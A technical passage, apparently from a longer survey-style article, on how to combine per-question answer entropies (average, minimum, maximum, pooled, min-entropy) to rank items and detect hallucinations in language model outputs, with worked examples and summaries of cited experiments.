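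Because the model answers each question in a separate run, the answers are independent, and the sum of their entropies is the entropy of the complete set of answers. Item A's sum is 4.83 nats, and exp(4.83) is about 125, the number of equally likely ways to fill in all four answers (1 × 5 × 5 × 5). Item B's sum is 2.00 nats, the same entropy as a choice among about 7.4 equally likely sets of answers.

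Dividing the sum by J gives the average entropy per question. This doesn't change the ranking if every item has the same number of questions. If the numbers differ, the average is a better guide to the error rate, while the sum is a better guide to the number of errors. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar point about tokens. The entropy of a whole completion is the sum of contributions from each step, so uncertain completions accumulate more entropy the longer they are, and dividing by length removes this effect.

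Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question with 70% probability and another with 30%. The entropy measured from five samples has a standard deviation of 0.24 nats across runs of the test. The average over ten such questions has a standard deviation of 0.07 nats.

### The case for the minimum

The minimum suits a search. An investigator might want to find out whether a model has learned anything about a confidential project, without knowing in advance which questions the model can answer. The argument for ranking by the minimum has four premises:

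- The investigator needs one piece of knowledge, not a complete account.
- A question with scattered answers is weak evidence against the item, because the model may know something that the question did not reach.
- Consistent answers to a specific question are hard to produce without knowledge behind them.
- The investigator will use only the answer to the question with the lowest entropy, and will discard the rest.

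The last premise is easy to break in practice. A low minimum supports only one answer, but a system might select item A because of its unanimous answer and then show the user all four. Under the earlier assumption, 2.4 of the four would be wrong on average, compared with 0.8 for item B.

The third premise is the weakest. Answers can agree by chance, because the question is trivial, or because the model gives the same default reply to everything.

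### The maximum, for outputs that a single error ruins

Some outputs are only as good as their worst claim. One wrong dose in a treatment plan could injure a patient, however reliable the other doses are. The natural measure for such outputs is the maximum, the highest of the item's entropies. It is 1.61 nats for A and 0.50 for B, so it ranks them in the same order as the average. The two measures would differ on an item with nine unanimous answers and one five-way split, which has a low average of 0.16 nats but the same maximum as A.

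The term "minimum" can be confusing because many authors score confidence instead of uncertainty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the confidence of the least certain claim, which corresponds to the maximum entropy. The paper suggests this score for high-risk uses in which flagging any possibly unsupported claim matters more than estimating how accurate the response is on average.

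As an output gets longer, the maximum can rise but not fall. To some extent it should rise, because a response with 25 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, has only a 60% chance of being entirely right. But the maximum also rises if just one of the questions has several good answers, and the filter then withholds a correct output.

### More questions make the minimum fall

Adding a question can only lower the minimum entropy or leave it unchanged. An item with twenty questions therefore has an advantage in the ranking over an item with four, even if the model knows equally little about both.

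Chance agreement explains much of this advantage. If a question again has true probabilities of 70% and 30%, five samples all agree with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.17. The measured entropy is then zero, although the true entropy is 0.61 nats. If an item has ten such questions, the chance of at least one unanimous result is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 85%. The next table shows how the two measures behave as J grows.

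| Number of questions | Expected average (nats) | Expected minimum (nats) | Chance of a minimum of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 85% |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 98% |

The average is also below the true value, because small samples underestimate entropy, but it doesn't drift as J grows. The minimum does, so items ranked by minimum entropy need the same number of questions.

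Chance agreement mostly affects half-known answers and rarely affects blind guesses. Five samples from an even five-way split agree only 0.16% of the time, so ten such questions produce a false zero in 1.6% of cases. About 99% of unanimous runs on the 70/30 question give the more common answer. The filter therefore usually selects the model's most common answer, but scores an answer with 70% probability as if it were certain. Chance agreement could also affect item B. If each of its questions truly splits 80/20, repeating the test with ten new samples per question would give B a minimum of zero 37% of the time, tying it with A.

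Statisticians call this kind of effect the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse. Picking the best of several noisy measurements tends to select one that was lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) examines the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the software kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final version's score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on questions not used in the selection. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

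In Hu and Tang's model, the size of the curse depends on the number of candidates and the noise. If all the candidates are equally good and the errors follow a normal curve, the best of four looks better than it is by about 1.03 standard deviations of the error, and the best of sixteen by about 1.77. Measured entropies do not follow a normal curve, since five samples split between two possible answers can give only three different values. But the error is in the same direction and also grows with the number of questions.

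### Four ways to reduce chance agreement

Drawing more samples per question makes accidental unanimity rarer. The 70/30 question gets unanimous answers 17% of the time with five samples, but only 2.8% of the time with ten.

Another option is to replace the minimum with a low quantile, such as the second- or third-lowest entropy, so that an item can't pass because a single question had low entropy by chance. A third option is to find the question with the lowest entropy, sample new answers to that question alone, and accept the item only if they agree with the old ones. The table compares these rules for an item with ten 70/30 questions. The model has no certain answer to any of them, so every pass is a false alarm when the goal is to detect knowledge.

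| Rule for accepting the item | Samples drawn | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one question is unanimous in five samples | 50 | 85% |
| At least two questions are unanimous in five samples | 50 | 53% |
| At least three questions are unanimous in five samples | 50 | 24% |
| At least one question is unanimous in ten samples | 100 | 25% |
| One unanimous question is chosen, and five fresh samples repeat its answer | 55 at most | 14% |

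The fresh sample takes little compute because it retests only one question. It also rarely rejects answers the model knows, since an answer that the model gives 99% of the time passes the retest 95% of the time. The low quantile needs no extra samples, but it can miss items that the search is meant to find. An item like A, with one known answer among many scattered ones, would fail a rule that requires two unanimous questions.

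Five fresh answers give a fairer estimate of the winning question's entropy than the original five because they played no part in selecting that question, but the estimate is still noisy. Similarly, Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, while single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. A system that reports the entropy to a user should report the fresh value.

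A fourth option is to correct the minimum by calculation. Hu and Tang shrink the winner's measured advantage towards the mean of the candidates. Applied to entropies, the formula is

corrected minimum = average + h² × (minimum − average), where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s² is the variance of the true entropies between an item's questions, and e² is the variance of the measurement error. h² is 0 if the questions differ only through noise, which makes the corrected minimum equal to the average, and 1 if there is no noise, which leaves the minimum unchanged. For an item with an average of 0.50, a minimum of 0 and an h² of 0.4, the corrected value is 0.30. In one test by Hu and Tang with 16 questions, this kind of shrinking reduced the winners' mean overstatement from 5.0 percentage points to within 0.6. The correction is only approximate for entropies from five samples, because the formula assumes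 normal errors.

### Agreement that shows nothing about the item

More samples do not help if the model really gives the same uninformative answer every time, which can happen when the question is trivial. Bouchard and colleagues discuss the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains its own answer, so a consistent "yes" verifies almost nothing. If software writes many questions about each item, a few will probably be this easy, and taking the minimum will select them.

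Refusals can also make the minimum misleadingly low. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to decline unanswerable questions produce "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy alone can't distinguish it from a confident correct answer. An item the model always answers with "I don't know" could then have a minimum of zero and rank at the top. The fix is to detect refusals and either exclude them from the minimum or assign them the highest possible entropy.

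Vague replies are harder to detect than refusals. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles it tested often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong. If an oracle outputs "the model is processing information" in every sample, the entropy over meanings is zero. It is also zero if the oracle always outputs "No".

When J runs over contexts, a context can itself make the model's answers agree. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, the model's entropy was 0.0013 nats with a misleading passage and 0.0021 with a passage that supported the right answer. Taking the minimum gave the wrong answer because the model was more certain when it repeated a clear false statement.

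A baseline for each question helps with trivial questions and default replies. The simplest baseline is the question's average entropy over many items, which the system subtracts from each item's entropy before taking the minimum. Suppose the answers to "Did this poet write poems?" have zero entropy for every poet, while answers about birth years average 1.20 nats. A unanimous answer then scores 0 on the trivial question and −1.20 on the birth year, so the minimum correctly selects the birth year.

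Subtraction alone can also discard real knowledge. If a model knows the native country of every poet in the collection, that question has a baseline of zero too. Comparing answers across items distinguishes this case from a default answer. If the model consistently answers "Portugal" for one poet and "Chile" for another, its answers depend on the item, but if it answers "No" for every item, that answer is probably a default.

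Each wording of a question needs its own baseline. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an activation oracle on 16 cases in which the activations covered text where the model had already stated its answer, so a working oracle should have been able to report it. The oracle was right in 2 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. Each question therefore needs testing both on items where the right answer is known to be available and on items where there is nothing to find.

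### Unanswerable questions and the average

The average has the opposite weakness because it counts unanswerable questions. Suppose that item C has ten questions, two with unanimous answers and eight with even five-way splits because no source records the answers. Its average is 1.29 nats, but it would be zero without those eight questions. Item D has ten questions that all split 5, 3, 2, for an average of 1.03 nats. D ranks higher, although none of its answers has a consensus share above 50% and two of C's have a share of 100%.

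The signal gets weaker as the number of questions, J, grows. Replacing a five-way split with a unanimous answer lowers the average by 1.61/J nats, which is 0.40 with four questions but only 0.08 with twenty. Ordinary differences in question difficulty can easily hide a change that small.

Questions with several good answers also raise the average, even when the model makes no error. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has at least five correct answers. Asking for the complete list of her professions would avoid the problem.

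If every item gets the same questions, unanswerable ones raise all the averages by similar amounts and have little effect on the ranking. They distort it most when software writes different questions for each item. Subtracting a baseline from the average works only if the items share questions, so with custom questions it is better to remove the unsuitable ones beforehand. Removing questions just because their entropy is high would make the average close to a minimum, and just as easily misled by answers that agree by chance.

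The average does not drift with J, but it is noisier for items with few questions, so these items tend to collect at both ends of the ranking. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a case in which six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the state's smallest 3%, four times as many as expected from their share of schools. With so few pupils, a few unusually good or bad results can change a small school's average a lot. A biography with two questions can come first in a ranking for the same reason.

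A low average entropy also doesn't show that the consistent answers are right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) averages an oracle's entropy over about 300 sets of activations. To check correctness, it also divides the probability of the correct word by the probability of the oracle's top choice. This ratio is near 1 when the correct word is the top choice or almost as probable, and near 0 when it is much less probable. Because the ratio requires known answers, it can be used to test a filter but not to replace one.

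### Rewordings should share one pool of answers

If the J questions are rewordings of one question, averaging their entropies can miss a contradiction. Suppose an oracle tends to choose the option named last. When asked whether a model is "in evaluation or in deployment", it answers "deployment" in nine samples out of ten. When the order is reversed, it answers "evaluation" in nine out of ten. Each wording has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the average and the minimum are both 0.33, and the oracle looks fairly certain even though its usual answer depends entirely on the order of the options.

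Pooling the samples before computing the entropy shows the problem. The 20 answers split ten to ten, which gives 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers. If the oracle had answered "deployment" nine times out of ten in both orders, the pooled entropy would have stayed at 0.33. With equal numbers of samples per wording, the pooled entropy is never lower than the average, and the gap between them measures how much the answers depend on the wording.

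*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a similar correction. It averages the difference between the oracle's scores for the two words over both orders, so a preference for the last option tends to cancel out. Pooling makes sense only when the questions have the same right answer. If birth years were mixed with birthplaces, the answers would vary even if the model knew both perfectly.

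### Min-entropy is a different quantity

Information theory has a measure called min-entropy, which is not the minimum entropy of an item. Min-entropy describes the answers to a single question:

H_∞ = −ln(largest p)

The largest p is the consensus share, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer. Min-entropy therefore contains the same information, and ranking questions by either gives the same order. The "minimum" in min-entropy is the smallest value of −ln p among the answers to one question, whereas the minimum entropy of an item is the smallest Shannon entropy among several questions.

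*Secure Identification in The Isolated Qubits Model* (2015) explains that cryptographers use min-entropy because it is the most conservative member of a family called the Rényi entropies. An attacker who gets one guess at a password will choose the likeliest one, and the chance of success depends only on the largest probability. The family has the formula

H_α = ln(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

where the order α controls how much weight the common answers get. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy, and as α grows without limit, it approaches min-entropy. Two splits of ten samples with the same consensus share show the effect.

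| Measure | Split 8, 2 | Split 8, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0: ln of the number of answers | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Order 1: Shannon entropy | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Order 2: −ln of the chance that two draws agree | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Infinite order: min-entropy | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Shannon entropy is higher for the second split because the two samples that differ from the most common answer also differ from each other. Min-entropy depends only on the consensus share, which is the fraction of samples that give the most common answer. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes this share as the most common way to get a confidence score from repeated samples.

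With five samples per question, the choice between Shannon entropy and consensus share (the share of samples that give the most common answer) hardly matters. Five samples can split in only seven ways, and entropy never reverses the consensus share's ranking. It only breaks ties, for example between 3, 2 (0.67 nats) and 3, 1, 1 (0.95 nats). With six or more samples, the two measures can disagree. A split of 7, 1, 1, 1 has an entropy of 0.94 nats and a consensus share of 70%, while a split of 5, 5 has a lower entropy of 0.69 nats but a share of only 50%. If the system will use the most common answer, consensus share is the more direct measure here, because an answer with a 70% share is more likely to be right than one with a 50% share. Entropy is more useful when the extent of the disagreement also matters.

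An early comparison of the two as filters, in *MoT* (Memory-of-Thought; Li and Qiu, 2023), slightly favoured entropy. Li and Qiu had ChatGPT answer a set of questions without known answers, trying each one several times. For each question, they saved one line of reasoning that led to the most common answer, and later gave the model relevant saved examples to help with new questions. Because wrong examples could mislead the model, they removed every question whose answer entropy was above a threshold. Without this filter, the method did slightly worse on some question sets than ordinary prompting with a few fixed examples.

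Li and Qiu compared their filter with an earlier one that used the number of samples agreeing with the most common answer. When both filters removed the same fraction of questions from DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, the answers kept by the entropy filter were slightly more accurate. This result comes from one dataset and a 2023 model. The advantage must disappear at the strictest setting, where both filters keep only the questions on which all samples agree.

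## What experiments show about averaging and taking the minimum

A search of work on activation oracles and long-form factuality found no experiment that ranked the same items by both average and minimum entropy and checked the two rankings against known answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) collected answers that would allow this comparison. They asked activation oracles about 20 secret words, using three questions and 100 different prompts for each word, but they scored every combination separately. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that used one of the two measures, or something close to it, and from studies of token entropies within a single answer.

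### Averaging over questions about one claim

Farquhar and colleagues tested averaging on biographies. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about each of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The simplest check would be to generate each sentence again and see whether it changes. But the new sentence may describe the person's family where the old one described a profession, so the entropy would partly measure the order in which the model presents its facts. The researchers used a less direct procedure:

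1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims. The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers marked 45 of them as wrong by hand.
2. For each claim, the model writes six questions that the claim might answer. The instructions ask for varied questions with short answers, and rule out yes-no questions and any question that contains a fact from the claim.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times. The prompt includes the biography up to that point.
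4. Software puts the three new answers and the original claim into groups by meaning and computes the entropy of the four.
5. The claim's score is the average of its six entropies.

The item here is a single claim, and checking it takes 18 new answers. For a biography with seven claims, that is 126.

GPT-4 often declined to answer, while the smaller models in the question-answering tests rarely did. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set that question's entropy to the maximum so that consistent refusals would not make a claim look reliable.

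Average entropy had a higher AUROC and a higher average accuracy over all cut-offs than two simpler checks. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), showed GPT-4 the new answers, asked ten times whether the claim was true, and used the share of "yes" replies. When the filter rejected fewer than 20% of the claims, the remaining claims were most accurate with average entropy. At 20%, P(True) was slightly ahead. Since 30% of the claims were wrong, a filter would have to reject at least 30% to remove every error.

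The test covered only 150 claims, 45 wrong and 105 right, so the AUROC of around 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04 even if the claims are independent, and claims from the same biography may not be. The result supports averaging as a workable method, but it does not show that averaging beats the minimum or the maximum, because the two checks it was compared with did not use entropy.

### Why averaging suits badly aimed questions

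Farquhar and colleagues say that question writing is the main source of errors in their procedure. Some questions missed obvious aspects of the claim, so they asked for two batches of three. A few bad questions can have little effect on an average, but a minimum or maximum may depend entirely on one question.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Each claim gets six questions, and each question has an independent one-in-five chance of being badly aimed. If the claim is right, well-aimed questions have zero entropy and badly aimed ones get scattered answers. If the claim is wrong, well-aimed questions get scattered answers, and badly aimed ones have zero entropy because they ask about details the claim gets right. All questions with scattered answers have the same entropy.

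The minimum is then zero for nearly every correct claim, but also for 74% of incorrect ones, because one bad question out of six is enough to bring it to zero. Its AUROC is 0.63, worse than using one question chosen at random, while the average has an AUROC of 0.99. The maximum does as badly as the minimum, because one bad question makes a correct claim look unreliable.

The order of the methods changes in a search for hidden knowledge, where finding the one answer the model knows matters more than tolerating a bad question. Suppose each item worth finding has one question that the model always answers consistently and five that it can't answer, while all six questions about every other item are unanswerable. The entropies of unanswerable questions vary around 1.2 nats with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 1% of these questions have zero entropy by chance.

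| Score | AUROC for claims with badly aimed questions | AUROC in a search for one known answer |
|---|---|---|
| One question chosen at random | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Average of six | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Minimum of six | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The 0.99 is much too optimistic because real misses are not independent. A claim that is hard to turn into one good question will probably get several bad ones. The biography test resembles the middle column because all six questions concern one claim that is either right or wrong. Bakman and colleagues also used questions about single claims when they found that averaging worked best overall. Neither result is much evidence about the search case.

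### Entropy loses track of the claim under test

With four answers per question, the entropy can take only five values: 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39 nats. A value of 0.56 means that three answers agree and one differs. The differing answer may be one of GPT-4's three new answers, with the other two supporting the claim, or it may be the claim itself, contradicted by all three. The second case is much stronger evidence of an error, but the entropy is the same in both.

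Averaging cannot recover this information, because none of the six entropies contains it. If three new answers contradict a claim on each of the six questions, its average entropy is 0.56. A claim whose answers split two to two on every question averages 0.69 and looks less reliable, although half of those answers match it. Counting the new answers that match each claim would rank the two correctly.

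*Anchor and Check* (2026) tests a score of this kind. The score compares one answer, the anchor, with an answer to a different prompt and an answer from a different model. Across the full set of tests, its AUROC was 0.023 higher than that of semantic entropy with ten samples. A grouping error might also affect this score less than it affects entropy, because it matters only if it involves the anchor, whereas it can change the size of several groups used to calculate entropy. The researchers did not test this.

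On the same three models, semantic entropy did no better with ten samples than with five. This suggests that changing the prompt or the model can reveal more than sampling the same question five more times. The score uses both a different prompt and a second model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the prompt.

### Pooling answers that several questions lead to

Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, varied the question but used only one model. They had noticed that a model may confidently give a wrong answer to a question, then give the right one while working on a related question that depends on the same fact. Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, uses such related questions to test how firmly the model holds an answer.

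One example is "What type of cancer kills the most women in the U.S.?" The related questions are about which organ this cancer affects, its most common symptom, and which public health programmes try to prevent it. Answering each one requires the answer to the original question, so the software can extract that answer from the reply.

The method runs five copies of the model. One gets the original question, one gets a rewording, and the other three usually get related questions on different aspects of the topic. In each round, a copy receives the question and answer of another copy that disagrees with it, and can keep or change its answer. The rounds end when all copies agree, when no copy has changed its answer for two rounds, or after a fixed number of rounds.

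Each copy's final answer then gets a weight that depends on how often the copy changed its answer:

w_j = (R − r_j + 1) / Σ (R − r_j + 1)

R is the number of rounds, r_j is the number of rounds in which copy j changed its answer, and the sum runs over the five copies. Suppose that after three rounds four copies answer "lung cancer" and the fifth answers "breast cancer". Of the four, two never changed their answer and two changed once, while the fifth changed every time. The unscaled weights are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1, so lung cancer gets 14/15 of the total and the entropy is 0.24 nats. With equal weights, the entropy would be 0.50 nats.

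This is a single entropy over a weighted pool of answers, not an average of five entropies. Each copy ends with one answer, so its own entropy, and the average and minimum over the copies, would all be zero. The method measures uncertainty only through disagreement between questions. Pooling works only because every question leads to the same target answer, so it could not be used for separate facts about one person.

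Feng and colleagues compared their method with semantic entropy from five samples of the original question. The table gives the AUROC for each collection.

| Questions | Claude 3 Sonnet, semantic entropy | Claude 3 Sonnet, DiverseAgentEntropy | Llama 3 70B, semantic entropy | Llama 3 70B, DiverseAgentEntropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known subjects (PopQA) | 0.693 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.651 |
| Less-known subjects (PopQA) | 0.887 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
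| Questions with a false assumption (FalseQA) | 0.753 | 0.802 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Stable facts (FreshQA) | 0.694 | 0.836 | 0.632 | 0.697 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.568 | 0.624 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| All | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 0.713 |

The gain is larger for Claude, the stronger of the two models. The bottom row depends heavily on the collection of questions that contain a false assumption, which makes up more than half of the 3,280 questions. Llama gained nothing on that collection.

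DiverseAgentEntropy also takes more computation, with about 25 calls to the model compared with five samples for ordinary repeated sampling. Feng and colleagues did not test semantic entropy with 25 samples, but results in *Anchor and Check* did not improve from five to ten samples, which makes it less likely that extra samples alone would have closed the gap.

### Different questions also cause false alarms

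The discussion between copies is essential. Feng and colleagues tested a simpler filter without it, in which they asked Claude five different questions and accepted an answer only if enough of the five replies agreed. The next table compares this filter with ordinary repeated sampling and with the more lenient version of their own filter.

| Filter for Claude 3 Sonnet | Accuracy of accepted answers | Questions refused |
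|---|---|---|
| Five samples of the original question | 82.3% | 12.9% |
| Five different questions, no discussion | 85.8% | 34.2% |
| Five different questions with discussion | 85.2% | 14.2% |

Without the discussion, varying the question raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, but the filter refused more than twice as many questions. Many of the additional refusals were probably unnecessary. When all five copies eventually agreed on the right answer, about 19% of their first-round answers had been wrong. On TruthfulQA, the figure was about 30% for both models.

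Feng and colleagues examined 45 such cases to find out why a model that could reach the right answer had started with a wrong one. In 42% of them, the wording of the related question was very different from the original. In 22%, a wrong answer was better known in that context. For instance, one model answered "Cristiano Ronaldo" when the right answer was the less famous footballer Ali Daei. In another 20%, the extra context in the question was more closely connected to a different answer.

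When a ranking uses several questions per item, a model can know a fact and still give scattered or wrong answers to some of the questions that depend on it. Averaging the entropy counts each of those questions against the item. Taking the minimum ignores them, but it may select the question whose wording pushed the model towards a popular wrong answer, because the model can give such an answer consistently.

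Discussion can produce false agreement. On 50 questions that the models could not answer, the copies settled on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and continued to disagree in 36%. In the remaining 10%, they agreed on a wrong answer, which gives an entropy of zero. The method refuses whenever "I don't know" is the most common answer, so agreement on that response does no harm, but the filter cannot detect a wrong answer that all the copies share.

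### When the lowest entropy means that the model does not know

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an experiment that uses a minimum. Its score is the lowest of several entropies, but a low score indicates missing knowledge, the opposite of what it would indicate in a filter.

The aim was to distinguish missing knowledge from a choice among several good answers when predicting the next token. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has only one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many good ones, but the entropy may be high after either.

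Their in-context learning test starts with the model's most probable next tokens. For each one, the software builds a new prompt containing the original text, that token, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again. The model then predicts the next token again, with a completed copy of the text earlier in the prompt. The software computes the entropy of each new prediction and keeps the lowest.

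The hint can change the prediction a lot if the model has not learned the relevant fact well. Suppose a model asked which country Vänern is in gives four countries probabilities of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, an entropy of 1.37 nats. With the hint "Finland" in the prompt, it might give Finland 90% and divide the rest equally among the others, which lowers the entropy to about 0.43 nats even though the hint is wrong (Vänern is in Sweden). After "Vänern is", a hint such as "a" should have less effect, because the model has learned that many different words can follow.

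Ahdritz and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in a small model trained on artificial questions. Some questions had a fixed answer that the model could memorize, and others got a new random answer every time. Each question began with a marker indicating its type. When the prompt included an answer, the model copied it for fixed-answer questions, whether or not it was correct, and ignored it for random ones.

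When a model has firmly learned a fact, its entropy is low with or without the hint, so a low minimum signals missing knowledge only if the entropy was high before the hint. The researchers therefore restricted the test to tokens whose entropy before the hint was between 2 and 4 bits (1.39 to 2.77 nats).

| Entropy without a hint | Lowest entropy with a hint | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model holds a firm answer, which may be right or wrong |
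| High | Low | The model lacks the knowledge and copies the hint |
| High | High | Several continuations are good |

If some prompts contain a suggested answer, an ordinary minimum-entropy filter cannot distinguish the top two rows, and it would pass exactly the items on which the model is easiest to persuade. Hsu and colleagues' misleading passage shows the same danger, since it lowered the entropy more than the helpful one did. The J questions about an item should therefore not contain candidate answers, and the prompt for each question should not include earlier answers.

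### How well the in-context test works

Ahdritz and colleagues could not label missing knowledge directly, so they used a larger model as a substitute. They counted the smaller model's uncertainty as missing knowledge if the larger model was almost certain of the next token, and as a choice among several good continuations if the larger model was about as uncertain. Either model's most likely token could still be wrong.

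With LLaMA models, the test had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 on new Wikipedia articles. The small model's original entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56, close to guessing, partly because the researchers had selected tokens with similar entropies. Where the test reached 0.71, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.94, but unlike the test, the classifier requires labels from the larger model for training.

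The researchers argued for the minimum but did not compare it with the average. They reasoned that the score should detect copying, and that one successful hint is enough to reveal it. They considered weighting the entropies by each hint's probability, but decided against it because the choice of hints seemed to make little difference.

Another of their checks shows that taking the minimum adds little. With only the most likely token as a hint, there is just one entropy, and the AUROC was 0.65. Taking the lowest entropy from five hints raised it to 0.67, and from twenty hints to 0.68. Most of the signal therefore comes from giving the model a hint at all. Using ten random tokens as hints gave 0.61, so even implausible suggestions worked to some extent.

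Removing the marker between the two copies of the text had a larger effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the marker makes the hint look like a separate document, and so like new evidence about the world. The test failed on Pythia, another family of open models. Its AUROC on Wikipedia text was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than the original entropy's, because Pythia tends to repeat whatever is in the prompt whether or not it lacks knowledge.

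### An average built on the same effect

The iterative-prompting measure relies on the same tendency to copy. Park and Cho adapted it to distinguish cases where the model lacks knowledge from cases where a question has several good answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes a version for computer programs. It prompts the model for several programs, adds each one to the original prompt and prompts the model again. It then groups the programs and calculates the mutual information between the first and second answers, which measures how much one depends on the other.

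Mutual information can be written as a difference between two entropies:

mutual information = entropy of all second answers pooled − average entropy of the second answer after each first answer

The average weights each first answer by its probability. If the first answer has no influence, the second answers have the same distribution whichever one is in the prompt, and the mutual information is zero. If a model starts with two equally likely answers and always repeats the one in its prompt, the pooled second answers split evenly and have an entropy of 0.69 nats. The entropy after each first answer is zero, so the mutual information is also 0.69 nats. If the model repeats the first answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

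In the earlier example of an oracle that tends to choose the option named last, the gap between the pooled and average entropies measured how much the answers depended on the order of the options. Here the same gap measures how much they depend on a suggestion. The in-context test takes the minimum of the entropies that follow each hint, while the iterative measure subtracts their average from the pooled entropy. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented case with two answers, P and Q, that are equally likely at the start.

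| Behaviour of the model | Entropy after hint P | Entropy after hint Q | Minimum | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats either hint 99% of the time | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Repeats P 99% of the time, ignores Q | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The minimum is the same for both models, although one follows any suggestion and the other follows only one of the two. Mutual information is much higher for the more suggestible model. But it would be low for a model that has twenty plausible answers and copies only one of them, while the minimum would still reveal the copying. Ranking items involves the same trade-off, because the average reflects general behaviour and can hide an exception that the minimum would show.

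The measure needs good probability estimates. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* reports that weighting every sampled answer equally is not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so the version for programs uses the probabilities the model assigns. This version draws only three answers in each round. In one of the paper's examples, all three programs from a 6-billion-parameter model fell into separate groups, which leaves very little data for estimating how one answer depends on another.

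### Mean, maximum and minimum inside a single answer

Researchers have compared more ways of combining entropies at the token level. Each token in an answer has its own entropy, computed from the probabilities of all the tokens that could have appeared at that point. *Complexity-aware fine-tuning* (2025) includes the mean and maximum of these entropies among its measures of question difficulty.

*CrossHallu* (2026) compares token entropy in hallucinated and sound answers from six models to questions in English and Arabic. The minimum token entropy generally separated the two kinds of answer less well than the maximum. It was still somewhat informative, because in several models some hallucinated answers had an unusually high minimum, meaning that even their most predictable token was less certain than usual.

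The minimum's weakness is unsurprising because almost every answer, true or false, contains a token that the model can predict with near certainty, such as the last part of a long name. Invented details are more likely to raise the maximum, at the point where the model has to choose a year or a place.

Using the whole distribution of token entropies seems to add little to using their average. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tests the whole distribution, so an answer with a few very uncertain tokens can score differently from one with moderate uncertainty throughout. For one model on eight question collections, the scores with this test differed by at most 0.021 from those with length-normalized entropy, which averages over the tokens. The new test scored higher on five collections and lower on three, with an average advantage of about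 0.005. The margins of error were between 0.026 and 0.049, so the results do not show a reliable difference.

A single summary can still be useful in practice. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) combined token entropies into one number for each of 2,000 model answers based on retrieved documents. When the number was below 0.6, 94% of the answers were factually grounded. When it was above 1.8, 72% were hallucinated. High entropy also correctly signalled problems that came from the search. The paper traced 67 of 100 high-entropy failures to a retrieved passage that was related to the question but contradicted the facts.

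### Between the average and the weakest claim

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes a compromise for long answers. It gives each claim a support score and combines the scores with a geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n numbers. Four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52, because the weak claim lowers the geometric mean more. If any score is zero or negative, the method flags the whole answer.

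The argument for this rule is that a summary is unfaithful if even one of its claims contradicts the source. That is a reason to choose the rule, but it does not test the rule against the arithmetic mean or the lowest score.

Average entropy already has some of this property. Let a question's confidence be 1 divided by its effective number of answers, or exp(−H). The geometric mean of the confidences is then exp(−average entropy), so both give the same ranking. Item A from the earlier example, with one unanimous question and three even five-way splits, has confidences of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their arithmetic mean is 0.40, but their geometric mean is 0.30. Averaging entropies therefore gives more weight to weak questions than averaging confidences does. However, entropy never gets high enough for a single bad claim to reject the whole answer, so a filter that needs this must add a separate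 rule.

### From tokens to questions

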